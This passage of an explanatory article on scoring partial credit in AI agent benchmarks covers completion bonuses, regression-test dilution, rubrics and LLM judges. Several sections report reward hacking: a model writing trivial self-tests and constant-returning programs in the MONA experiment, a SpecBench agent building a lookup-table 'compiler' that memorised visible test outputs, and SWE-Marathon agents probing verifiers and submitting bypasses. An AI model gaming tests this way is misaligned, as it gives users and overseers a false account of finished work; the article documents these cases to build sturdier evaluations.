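When the children are all critical or all non-critical, the score is their average. When both kinds are present, non-critical criteria can only take points away, so the designer can check for unwanted changes to other slides without rewarding an idle agent for making none.

To test their rubrics, the researchers had annotators produce two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, with different amounts of progress. The rubrics gave zero to all the attempts with no progress and full marks to 89 per cent of the perfect ones. They were less accurate in between, placing 44 per cent of attempts with "some progress" and 62 per cent of those with "significant progress" in the intended range. The overall ranking agreed well with the annotators' categories (Kendall correlation 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). These results cover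 the whole rubric, including the individual checks, so they don't isolate the effect of the formula. They suggest that a middling score is better for ranking attempts than for estimating how much of the work is complete.

PPT-Eval's formula gives the leak 0.53, which is high for an agent that sent company invoices to an outsider. For the office task, it would be better to gate only on that harm, by requiring that nobody but the intended recipient received the invoices. If the rest of the score is the average of the three checkpoints, the near miss scores 0.67 and the leak scores 0. An agent that hasn't yet sent an email passes the gate but earns no points for passing it.

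*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, similarly gives zero for failing any mandatory requirement and partial credit for other shortfalls. A cap is a softer penalty that limits the total score without reducing it to zero. *UniClawBench* (2026) combines percentage weights with caps, and its grader may adjust the weights somewhat but must still apply the caps. A submission with thorough evidence about the wrong target can therefore earn only partial credit.

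*VibeLifeBench* (2026) uses uneven weights instead. It tests personal assistants on simulated tasks that last weeks, such as planning a family trip or handling a rental dispute. Leaking personal information or exceeding a fixed budget lowers the score far more than a cosmetic mistake does, so that an agent can't offset an unsafe action with many routine successes. Checks on the final result and on constraints that span several stages together make up 19.1 per cent of all checks but 26.8 per cent of the weight. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, passed about 31 per cent of the checks in each of these two groups, compared with 44.9 per cent of the checks on individual stages.

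By these figures, an average check in the two heavier groups weighs about one and a half times as much as a check on a single stage. In a task with the median of 58 checks, such a check is worth about 2.4 per cent of the score. The most serious safety checks weigh more, but an agent that fails one can still make up some of the lost points on other checks. Uneven weights are reasonable for failures that a user would tolerate but count against the agent, while a gate is safer for failures that a user would not accept at all.

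### Paying extra for a finished task

Xu and colleagues wanted to give credit for progress while strongly encouraging agents to finish. Their formula is

score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0).

In one example, an agent managing a software project earns four of eight points by moving unfinished work to the next period, notifying the people responsible and copying the code. An unfinished attempt scores half the fraction of points it earns, so this one scores 0.25. An attempt with seven points would score about 0.44, and no unfinished attempt can reach 0.5.

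The 0.44 for seven of eight points follows the formula, as do other entries on the same leaderboard, such as 0.12 for one point of four and 0.14 for two of seven. Inspect Evals, a library of AI evaluations, includes a reimplementation of the benchmark with a note suggesting that the 0.44 "could be an error in the leaderboard scoring" and that seven of eight should earn at least 0.75. The reimplementation's own results mostly use the plain fraction, so an attempt with six of eight points scores 0.75 there and appears far ahead of the leaderboard's attempt with seven.

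The benchmark's original results are out of date, but they show how to work back from a score to the share of points earned. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3 per cent of tasks with an average score of 39.3 per cent. Doubling the score and subtracting the completion rate shows that it earned an average of 48.3 per cent of the points on each task. Since completed tasks earn all their points, it earned an average of about 26 per cent on the tasks it failed.

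A completion bonus can change which strategy pays best. Suppose an agent can make a shallow attempt, which collects the easy checkpoints and is certain to earn 0.8 of the points. Or it can make a full attempt, which completes the task with probability 0.6 and otherwise earns 0.3, perhaps because the hard part used up most of the time. Under a plain average, the expected scores are

shallow attempt = 0.80;

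full attempt = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

The shallow attempt scores higher, even though it never completes the task, and an agent trained on this score would have a reason to stop early. Under The Agent Company's formula, the order reverses:

shallow attempt = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40;

full attempt = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.66.

A much smaller bonus would be enough. If completion is worth a share b of the total and the checkpoints share the remaining 1 − b, the full attempt scores higher when

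0.72 × (1 − b) + 0.6 × b > 0.80 × (1 − b).

This simplifies to 0.6 × b > 0.08 × (1 − b), so b must exceed 0.08/0.68, or about 0.12.

That threshold depends heavily on how often the full attempt succeeds. With the other numbers unchanged, the bonus has to be about 0.49 at a success rate of 30 per cent and about 0.81 at 10 per cent. A designer rarely knows the success rate in advance, and it differs between agents. A fixed bonus may therefore encourage a strong agent to attempt the whole task but leave a weak one better off collecting easy points.

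Putting more weight on the final goal can have the same effect as a completion bonus. If the shallow attempt passes everything except a final checkpoint that holds only when the task is complete, raising that checkpoint from 0.20 of the points to about 0.29 is equivalent to the 0.12 bonus. The two methods differ when an agent can reach the final goal while failing another checkpoint, because it then earns the extra weight but not the bonus.

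Large completion bonuses make failed attempts harder to distinguish. The gap between four and seven points out of eight is 0.375 under a plain average but about 0.19 under The Agent Company's formula, and it approaches zero as the bonus approaches the whole score. Bonuses also make averages ambiguous. Under the same formula, an agent that earns 0.8 of the points on every task without finishing any averages 0.40, and so does one that completes 40 per cent of tasks and earns nothing on the rest.

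Grading errors also have a larger effect. If a verifier wrongly rejects one point of a perfect eight-point attempt, the score falls from 1 to 0.44 instead of 0.875. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving full credit when the final deliverable is correct but an evaluator misjudged an intermediate step.

The size of the bonus can also change which model ranks first. In one set of 25 *Bank-World* tasks, a Gemini model had a mean partial score of 0.513 and completed 38.5 per cent of attempts, while an Opus model scored 0.438 and completed 42.0 per cent. Gemini would rank first if the completion bonus made up half of the score, and Opus would overtake it only if the bonus made up more than about 68 per cent. The models' mean scores have wide, overlapping uncertainty intervals, so neither ranking is reliable.

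The right bonus depends on what unfinished work is worth to the user. Four pieces of furniture out of five may be worth nearly four fifths of the order, so a score for that task needs little or no bonus. A server that has been built but doesn't respond is of little use, so a large bonus is justified.

### Calibrating the score with empty and lazy work

A designer can test a scoring formula on submissions that deserve nothing. The twelve original office tests give the idle attempt 0.17 for causing no side effects. One correction is to rescale every score:

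corrected score = (score − idle score) / (1 − idle score).

This lowers the idle attempt's score to 0 and the near miss's score from 0.83 to 0.80, which is what the near miss would get if the designer dropped the two tests. Those tests detect real harm, though, so keeping them as gates or penalties is better than dropping them.

A lazy attempt can expose scoring problems that an empty one doesn't. Suppose an agent emails last month's report to the head of finance and stops. It passes two of the ten steps, sending an email and sending it only to the right person, so it scores 0.20 when the steps are pooled. The designer can fix this by making the email steps sequential, so that the agent gets credit for the recipient only if it attached the new export.

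In *MarrBench*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) calibrated a whole benchmark this way. In its 54 tasks, an agent looks at images and writes a program that draws a result, such as the outlines of objects. The program can't read the images, so the drawing must rely on what the agent saw. Each task is scored out of 100 and has two to five checkpoints, which can earn fractional credit.

Reference programs for 40 tasks all scored 100, and empty outputs scored 0. Lazy outputs, which contained no information from the image, averaged 0.6 and never exceeded 6.2. Conventional image-processing programs that could read the pixels averaged 16.6 on the 34 tasks where they applied. The researchers also introduced 66 deliberate errors, each aimed at a particular checkpoint, and 78.6 per cent of the lost points came from the intended checkpoints.

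These checks exposed 12 defects in the verifiers, instructions and supporting data, which the researchers fixed before the main runs. In one task, the order of the video frames in the data revealed information about their order in time, which was worth 28.9 points. Some checkpoints also have gates against one-sided strategies. On an edge-drawing task, for example, credit for finding the true edges depends on the share of drawn edges that are correct, so an agent gains little by marking edges everywhere.

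Calibrating with worthless submissions doesn't determine how much credit partial success deserves. Within the same tasks, all ten models scored 14.0 to 36.4 percentage points higher on coarse checkpoints than on pixel-level ones, so the balance between the two affects every score. After the main runs, Tang and colleagues raised the average share of weight on pixel-level checkpoints from 49 to 70 per cent and rescored the saved outputs. This lowered each model's score by 1.8 to 6.0 points but didn't change the ranking. The agents had seen the original weights during their runs, so they did the work under a more lenient standard than the one used for the new scores.

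## Scoring code by the fraction of tests it passes

Most software projects already have automated tests, which run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones. A designer who grades code can often use these tests instead of writing checkpoints. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) gives the example of a repair that should make ten failing tests pass. A patch that makes seven of them pass has a test fraction of 0.70.

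Tests normally count equally, so whoever wrote the suite also set the weight of each feature, usually without meaning to. Programmers write tests to catch mistakes, and they may write forty for a tricky feature and two for a simple one. The test fraction therefore depends on how many tests each feature has as well as on how much of the work is finished.

### Duplicate tests and easy tests

Suppose a coding agent must fix an invoice program that prints dates in the wrong format, ignores foreign currencies and miscounts refunds. Three of the suite's five tests check the date format in different months, and the other two faults have one test each. An agent that fixes only the dates scores 0.6, while one that fixes only the other two faults scores 0.4.

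Duplicates are harder to spot when they look different. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, compare tests by the programs that fail them. If two tests reject exactly the same programs, the second adds no information about those programs, even if its input is quite different. They estimate the effective number of tests in a suite of k tests as

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

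where ρ is the average correlation between the tests' results. Sixteen uncorrelated tests count as 16, but with an average correlation of 0.2 they count as only four. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) approaches the same problem through linear algebra. It treats test results as a table of zeros and ones, and uses the rank of the table, a measure of how many rows or columns are independent, to set an upper limit on the number of tests needed.

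Deleting every apparent duplicate is risky, because two tests that gave the same result on every program tried so far may give different results on the next one. Grouping the tests by feature and averaging the fraction passed in each group is safer. The agent that fixed only the dates then scores 0.33, and the one that fixed the other two faults scores 0.67.

Easy tests, such as one that only checks whether the program starts, raise almost every score and leave less room to distinguish good work from bad. InfraBench's difficulty weights reduce the influence of easy tests but can also favour faulty ones. Nunez and Najafirad instead value a test by how much its result reveals about whether a program is correct. A test has no value by this measure if every program passes it, every program fails it, or better programs tend to fail it. The method needs an initial, trusted measure of correctness,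 and they use the fraction of an existing set of reliable tests that a program passes.

### An untouched repository that scores 99 per cent

When an agent changes an existing program, the suite normally contains two kinds of test. Target tests fail before the work and should pass after it, while regression tests pass before the work and should still pass. Researchers often call them fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If the score combines both kinds, the regression tests can dominate the result.

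Suppose the invoice program has the five target tests and 500 regression tests. An agent that does nothing passes 500 of 505 tests and scores 99.0 per cent. Fixing all three faults adds only one percentage point. Breaking a working feature that has one test lowers the score by 0.2 points. An agent that fixes all three faults but breaks five such features therefore scores the same as one that does nothing.

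Real test suites can be nearly as lopsided. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 tasks that each require changes to at least two code repositories. The tasks have 2,815 target tests and 22,139 regression tests, so an agent that changed nothing would get a pooled score of 88.7 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 8.67 per cent of the target tests and 97.18 per cent of the regression tests, for a pooled score of 87.2 per cent. That is lower than the score for changing nothing, even though Gemini completed 10.83 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.6, the model in the best configuration, passed 81.74 per cent of the target tests and 98.84 per cent of the regression tests, for a pooled score of 96.9 per cent. Pooling therefore reduces the gap between the two models from 73 percentage points on the target tests to less than ten.

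### Separating new work from old

One remedy is to subtract what the program could already do. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure progress from an old version of a program towards its developers' later version. If the agent's version passes at least as many tests as the old one, its score is

change = (tests passed − tests passed at the start) / (tests the later version passes − tests passed at the start).

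If it passes fewer, the formula becomes

change = (tests passed − tests passed at the start) / (tests passed at the start).

The result is 0 for no change, 1 for closing the whole gap and −1 for breaking every test that used to pass. The table shows this result for the invoice program, along with separate fractions for the target and regression tests.

| Attempt | Pooled test fraction | Change from start | Target fraction | Regression fraction |
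|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes three target tests, breaks nothing | 0.996 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Passes all five, breaks one regression test | 0.998 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Passes all five, breaks five regression tests | 0.990 | 0 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Passes none, breaks one regression test | 0.988 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.998 |

Subtraction restores the scale but still lets new work cancel out damage. The attempt that fixed everything and broke five features gets zero, the same as the one that did nothing. The penalty for damage also depends on what else the agent did. Breaking one regression test lowers the score by 0.2 if the agent has passed some target tests, but by only 0.002 if it has passed none.

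Reporting the two fractions separately avoids this. *Same Model, Different Harness* uses the target fraction as its partial score, and *LoopsBench* (2026) tracks tests that the agent passed earlier and must keep passing. A regression fraction of 0.99 looks excellent but may mean five broken features. Chen and colleagues also count the share of tasks in which an agent never broke a passing test over up to 20 rounds of work. That share was below a quarter for most of the 20 models they tested, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded half.

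Code that breaks regression tests also tends to cause trouble later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed agents through three successive changes to the same code. Failures in earlier tests predicted which changes would hinder the next task, but none of the measured structural properties of the code did. This is a good reason to make passing regression tests a requirement for credit or to penalize regressions heavily.

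A strict gate requires very reliable tests. If each of 500 regression tests wrongly fails in one run out of a thousand, a perfect repair will fail at least one of them about 39 per cent of the time. The designer should therefore run the suite repeatedly on the unchanged program and fix or remove tests whose results vary.

Weighting tests by difficulty is not enough to prevent dilution. Suppose 99 per cent of attempts pass each regression test and 20 per cent pass each target test. InfraBench's formula gives each regression test a weight of 0.11 and each target test a weight of 0.9, so the untouched invoice program still scores 55 of 59.5 points, or 92 per cent. It makes more sense to separate the regression tests from the target tests first and then group or weight the target tests.

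Grouping tests by repository or task can change the results considerably. In *WideSWE*, GPT-5.6 passed 81.74 per cent of the target tests, but it passed every target test in only 65.61 per cent of the repositories and completed 42.50 per cent of the tasks. Gemini passed 8.67 per cent of the target tests but every target test in 16.60 per cent of the repositories, because the repositories it finished had fewer tests than average. *Same Model, Different Harness* gives each task equal weight regardless of its number of tests, which keeps the largest test suites from dominating the benchmark.

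### Keeping skipped and deleted tests in the denominator

Dividing by the number of tests run also lets an agent raise its score by running fewer. If a program passes six tests and crashes before the other four start, it scores six out of six. Deleting the four tests would have the same effect. The designer should therefore fix the list of tests in advance and count every missing result as a failure.

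Several benchmarks already keep failed runs in the denominator. *EngramBench* (2026) gives no credit for tests that crash or never start, but still counts them in the total. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which evaluates test suites on 619 tasks, includes all 619 in every rate so that leaving out failed runs can't raise a score. Wang and colleagues count missing and invalid results as failures. They also supply the hidden tests separately from the agent's files, so editing or deleting a local copy doesn't affect the score.

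A fixed denominator also counts failures that aren't the agent's fault. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 746 failed attempts at the very long programming tasks in their benchmark, *SWE-Marathon*. In 141 of them, the testing system had crashed before the agent took a step. Such attempts should be rerun. Dropping them is safe only if the agent could not have caused the crash.

The fixed list should contain only tests of what the task requires. Wang and colleagues took their hidden tests from developers' own changes and found that some rejected correct solutions. These tests required a particular file path or the exact wording of an error message, or checked features that nobody had requested. In one case, the researchers still checked that an invalid argument raises the right type of error but no longer required a certain phrase in the message. They then confirmed that the original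 code still failed the revised suites and that the developers' solution passed them.

### Agents that write their own tests

None of these remedies works if the agent writes the tests that decide its score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simple experiment. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a short Python problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to solve it.

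The model earned one reward for its tests and another for its program. A judge gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. By design, the judge did not consider whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for long code. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests. The researchers also had ten to twenty trusted tests for each problem, which they used only to measure the true quality of the programs.

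Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow it, so the model could earn more for the first step by writing tests that would be easy to pass in the second. Training improved its programs at first, but by about 300 to 400 training steps its tests were already becoming narrow. For a problem about capitalising every word in a sentence, for example, almost all of the tests used a single word.

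After about 500 steps, the model typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The tests were valid and correct, so the judge did not mark them down. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on the trusted tests.

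MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, used the same judge and rewards but trained each step only on its own reward. The test-writing step no longer received credit for the program's later success, so writing easy tests no longer helped. MONA's solution to the sorting problem did sort the list. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA received less measured reward than ordinary training but did better on the trusted tests.

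The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. Some of MONA's gain may therefore come from the model recovering skills that the prompt had suppressed. Without that prompt, the model still learned to write trivial tests under ordinary training, and under MONA it avoided them but learned nothing new. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, so in the second step the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

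A designer could also counter this particular exploit by improving the judge. Removing duplicates would have reduced the ten sorting tests to one, and a coverage check would have penalised the suite. *SWEPatchTest* measures how many incorrect patches a suite rejects, where a trivial suite would do badly, and how many correct ones it accepts, where a suite that rejects everything would fail.

Nunez and Najafirad use a similar idea in training. Their method, CoVer, trains one model to write both programs and tests, and rewards a test only if its results help separate better programs from worse ones. Across five programming benchmarks, it raised the average success rate of a seven-billion-parameter model from 30.18 to 35.94 per cent. An earlier method that also trains a model to write tests reached 34.52 per cent, so most of the gain isn't specific to CoVer. CoVer relies on trusted tests during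 training, so it can't replace them.

Where trusted tests exist, the simplest policy is to ignore the agent's own tests when scoring, as *EngramBench* does. An agent can still use its tests to check its work, but they may give false confidence. In one *SWE-Marathon* attempt, an agent reported 34,212 passes and no failures from its own test program, then failed the official tests. Its test program had silently accepted cases that should have been rejected.

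### Held-out tests that combine features

An agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them and does little else, even when other people wrote the tests. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, can reveal this. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used them on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

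Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the agent can run them as often as it likes. The held-out tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in a single query. The specification warns that people will use the features together, and a reference solution passes both suites. The researchers define

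gap = visible test fraction − held-out test fraction.

They call this the reward hacking gap. Agents came close to a perfect visible score on most tasks, but their held-out scores varied widely. Models that scored lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had larger gaps on average, though even the strongest models had some gap. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under three strategies for revising its code. Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

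The gap also grew with the size of the task. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 28 percentage points each time code size grows tenfold. The body gives 27 points, and specifies that this is the increase at the 90th percentile, not for a typical attempt. Only the worst tenth of attempts have a gap above the 90th percentile. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

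Larger programs are harder to build, but part of the growth may also come from the visible tests, which cover larger programs much more thinly. Tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or one test per 96 lines. Tasks with solutions over 25,000 lines average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 844.

In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

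Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table. Anyone who uses a test fraction to choose among several attempts can make the same mistake.

### Whether the gap measures gaming

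The memorising compiler is clearly reward hacking, but Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, but the 65-point gap between the two scores counts as reward hacking under their definition.

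There is a case for counting both, since the user gets a misleading score either way, and an agent that works only towards visible tests has little incentive to build the shared structure that the features need. But combined tests are also harder, so honest work can produce a gap. If each feature works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a test of one feature passes 90 per cent of the time and a test of three together passes 73 per cent, a gap of 17 points.

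Both explanations seem partly right. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the database gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do the work there but hadn't had enough reason to. But the compiler gap rose by 25 points, and the gap on several other tasks barely changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations difficult. The database result is imprecise because the task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points.

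Another compiler's results are even harder to describe as gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite, and nobody optimised it for *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that it wrongly accepted. Its developers had worked from a suite that contained only valid programs, so they had not tested whether it rejected invalid ones. This is better described as incomplete testing than as reward hacking caused by the structure of the suite, which is how Zhao and colleagues see it. The held-out suite also does more than combine visible features, since 61 of its 299 tests check for errors in invalid programs.

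A third suite, made up of new single-feature tests that the agent also never sees, would help separate these explanations. The memorising compiler would fail these tests, whereas a database whose features work separately should pass most of them but fail the combined tests. Until a benchmark includes such a suite, the gap is best read as how much the visible score overstates finished work. The held-out score should appear beside the gap, because a program that passes no visible or held-out tests has a gap of zero.

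### Partial scores for agents caught cheating

*SWE-Marathon* provides more direct evidence of gaming because Desai and colleagues searched the agents' trajectories for attempts to cheat. Its 20 tasks include rebuilding large programs in another language and writing a C compiler, with time limits of two to ten hours. Agents can use visible tests for most tasks, but a stricter hidden verifier determines the result. The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, for 1,300 attempts.

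A judge then read each trajectory, the submitted files and the verifier's output. In 13.8 per cent of attempts, it found at least one action that looked like an exploit, such as probing the verifier or drafting a way around it. In 10.2 per cent, or 132 attempts, the agent submitted work that contained a clear bypass, and none of these attempts earned any reward. The rate of submitted bypasses ranged from zero for MiniMax M2.7 and 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0 per cent for GPT-5.5.

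Desai and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, because the audit can find only exploits that leave a trace. The benchmark's defences stopped every bypass the audit identified, but an exploit that got past both the verifier and the judge would look like an honest pass. Before release, the researchers had agents search for ways to cheat and fixed 12 exploits found this way. During scoring, the verifiers use hidden tests, check that the agent hasn't altered the tests or tools, and give zero reward if they detect a bypass.

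Attempts caught cheating received zero reward, but their partial scores were not set to zero. Desai and colleagues used these partial scores for an additional analysis, taking the fraction of tests passed and, on some tasks, combining it with a rubric score for the user interface. They warn that an attempt caught cheating can still have a high partial score, because the cheating check is only one of many and the attempt may have passed or gamed the others. An honest agent can earn an equally high score. One attempt at the C compiler passed 778 of 780 visible tests before the agent stopped, and it received zero reward because the task required every test to pass. A partial score should give that attempt credit for its work, but a detected exploit should set both the partial score and the reward to zero.

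## Writing a rubric and checking the model that grades it

A designer needs a rubric and a judge for whatever a verifier can't check, such as whether a research report answers its question. That may be very little. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* lists 713 criteria for 87 tasks in which agents use software tools. Existing tests covered 82.3 per cent of them, a new program could have checked another 14.9 per cent, and only 2.8 per cent needed a judge. Those tasks came with verifiers, so the share that needs a judge is likely to be much higher for open-ended work.

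### Writing criteria that evidence can settle

Suppose the manager in the office task also wants the email to explain any invoice that is more than 60 days late. A designer might write a single criterion: "The email lists the late invoices and correctly explains the delays." If an agent lists every invoice but gives no reasons, neither yes nor no describes the work properly. Three criteria are clearer:

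- The email lists every invoice that is more than 60 days late.
- It gives a reason for each delay.
- Each reason matches the notes in the customer's account.

The judge needs the export for the first criterion, only the email for the second, and the account notes for the third. Together, the three criteria should be worth as many points as the original one.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) audited 300 criteria from existing benchmarks and found most of them easy to verify. They removed about 6 per cent of the criteria in their sources as ambiguous or unverifiable. These depended on subjective preferences or missing information, or combined several independent conditions. For example, nobody can verify that a report uses the "most up-to-date" information unless the rubric specifies a date or a source.

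Each criterion should also quote the part of the task it rests on. Two criteria in the office rubric described earlier have no such basis. One gives a point for looking up the address in the staff directory, which the manager never requested and which an agent that already knows the address doesn't need to do. The other gives a point for a covering email that explains the attachment, although the original request didn't mention one. The designer should drop the first criterion, and either drop the second or add it to the instructions. If both are dropped, the near miss earns six of eight points, or 0.75.

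As with checkpoints, each criterion's weight should reflect how much it matters to the user. The designer then lists the files or records that the judge will see for each criterion and lets the judge abstain if they don't contain enough evidence to decide. Otherwise, the judge has to guess whenever a log omits the relevant file.

Leaving abstentions out of a score can hide how uncertain it is. If a judge marks three criteria as met and one as unmet, and abstains on four, the score is 3/4, but the true score could be anywhere from 3/8 to 7/8. The designer should therefore report the share of criteria that the judge decided, or give the whole range.

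Asking the judge about one criterion at a time is also safer. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a verdict on one criterion can change depending on which others the judge grades in the same call, even though the work is the same. Peng and colleagues likewise found that grading criteria in batches saves money but reduces accuracy.

### PaperBench's weighted tree

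*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applied most of these rules on a large scale. The benchmark gives an agent one of 20 machine-learning papers and asks it to reproduce the results without using the original code. The agent must supply a script that runs the experiments, and it never sees the rubric.

Each rubric is a tree. The top describes a successful replication of the whole paper, the branches divide this into parts, and the leaves are single yes/no criteria. The researchers kept splitting until an expert who knew the paper could check a leaf in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 leaves in total. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks per paper.

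A judge gives each leaf 1 or 0, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, up to the top of the tree. For example, a small tree might have a method branch with weight 1 and a main experiment branch with weight 3. If the agent meets three of the method branch's four equally weighted leaves, that branch scores 0.75. The experiment branch has leaves for writing the code, running it and matching the published result, with weights of 1, 1 and 2. If the agent writes and runs the code but gets a different result, this branch scores 0.5. The final score is (1 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5) / 4, or about 0.56, even though the agent met five of the seven leaves.

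The tree prevents long lists of similar criteria from dominating the score. One paper's rubric has 1,963 leaves, and 1,815 of them check whether some part of the experiments ran. Those leaves would determine 92 per cent of the score if every leaf counted equally, but in the tree their share depends on the weights of the branches above them.

Before grading, the researchers copy the agent's work to a clean machine and run its script there. They then give the judge different evidence for each type of leaf.

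| Type of leaf | Question | Evidence besides documentation and the run script | F1 of the o3-mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code appear to implement this correctly? | Source code | 0.72 |
| Execution | Did this step run? | Source code and run log | 0.82 |
| Result match | Do the results agree with the paper? | Run log and files the run created or changed | 0.94 |

The clean run stops an agent from passing off an old results file as a new one. It may not stop a program that writes out memorised numbers, since the judge of the results doesn't see the source code.

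To test the judge, Starace and colleagues assembled partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the researchers compared the judge's grades with the human grades. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an overall F1 of 0.83 for about $66 per submission. The larger o1 reached 0.84 for about $830, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.59, and random guessing scored 0.49.

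The judge was least accurate on the code development leaves, where agents earned most of their partial credit. These leaves were included so that an agent could get credit for correct code before it produced the right results. But it is hard to tell whether code is correct without running it, so the score is least reliable for attempts that stop at writing code.

### Why PaperBench scores range from 21 to 93

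Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the original main experiment, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6 per cent.

Many of the far higher scores reported recently come from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only the code-development leaves and never runs the code. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Qwen reported 93.0 on this version for its Qwen3.8-Max model. On the full benchmark, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 33.7 for its own system of cooperating agents, AiScientist, and 29.5 for GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software.

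| Version | Agent | Judge | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 21.0 |
| Full, 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | GPT-5.4 | 29.5 |
| Full, 2026 | AiScientist with GLM-5 | GPT-5.4 | 33.7 |
| Code only, 2025 | o1 | o3-mini | 43.4 |
| Code only, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 |
| Code only, 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 |

Both the agents and the task differ. With the same agent software, o1 scored 24.4 per cent on the full version and 43.4 per cent on the code-only one. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between the two versions and recommend the cheaper, code-only one as a rough first indication. A score of 93 therefore means that a judge found nearly all the required code convincing, not that the agent reproduced 93 per cent of the research.

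The judges differ too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade three PaperBench tasks, even though that model had the lowest F1 of the five Starace and colleagues tested as judges. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version and the same judge.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a newer benchmark with 93 tasks from several disciplines, gives a better idea of what current agents can do. GPT-6 Astra led with a partial score of 59.1 per cent, but scored above 90 per cent on only 13 tasks. It averaged 72.7 per cent on modelling and 69.4 per cent on execution, but 52.8 per cent on validation. As on PaperBench, agents did better at building experiments than at establishing results.

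### Generating a checklist from the task and its tests

Few designers can spend weeks on the rubric for one task. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, people therefore write the rules for a good criterion once, and a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses them to write a checklist for every task. The model sees the task's instructions and official verifier but no attempts, outcomes or reference solutions, so it can't tailor the checklist to what a particular agent did.

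Each task's rubric has four to 15 items. Every item must quote the instructions word for word and state whether an existing test covers it, a new program could check it, or only a judge can decide. A program then rejects any item that quotes text missing from the instructions or cites a test that doesn't exist. This confirms that each item has a source, but not that the rubric covers everything the user needs.

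A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the log of an attempt and marks each rubric item as met, unmet or undecidable. It may count file contents and tool output as evidence, but not the agent's claims. The score is the number of items met divided by the number marked met or unmet.

The researchers also calculate a version of the score that includes the official result. If the attempt passed, a script marks every item with an existing test as met. If it failed, the script keeps the judge's verdicts and adds one unmet item, so an attempt that appeared to meet all nine items scores 9/10.

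The link to tests therefore helps little in scoring unfinished work. A failed result doesn't show which requirement failed, so the judge must still decide every item from the log, including those that a test covers. A designer who can save each test's result should use those results directly and leave only the remaining items to the judge.

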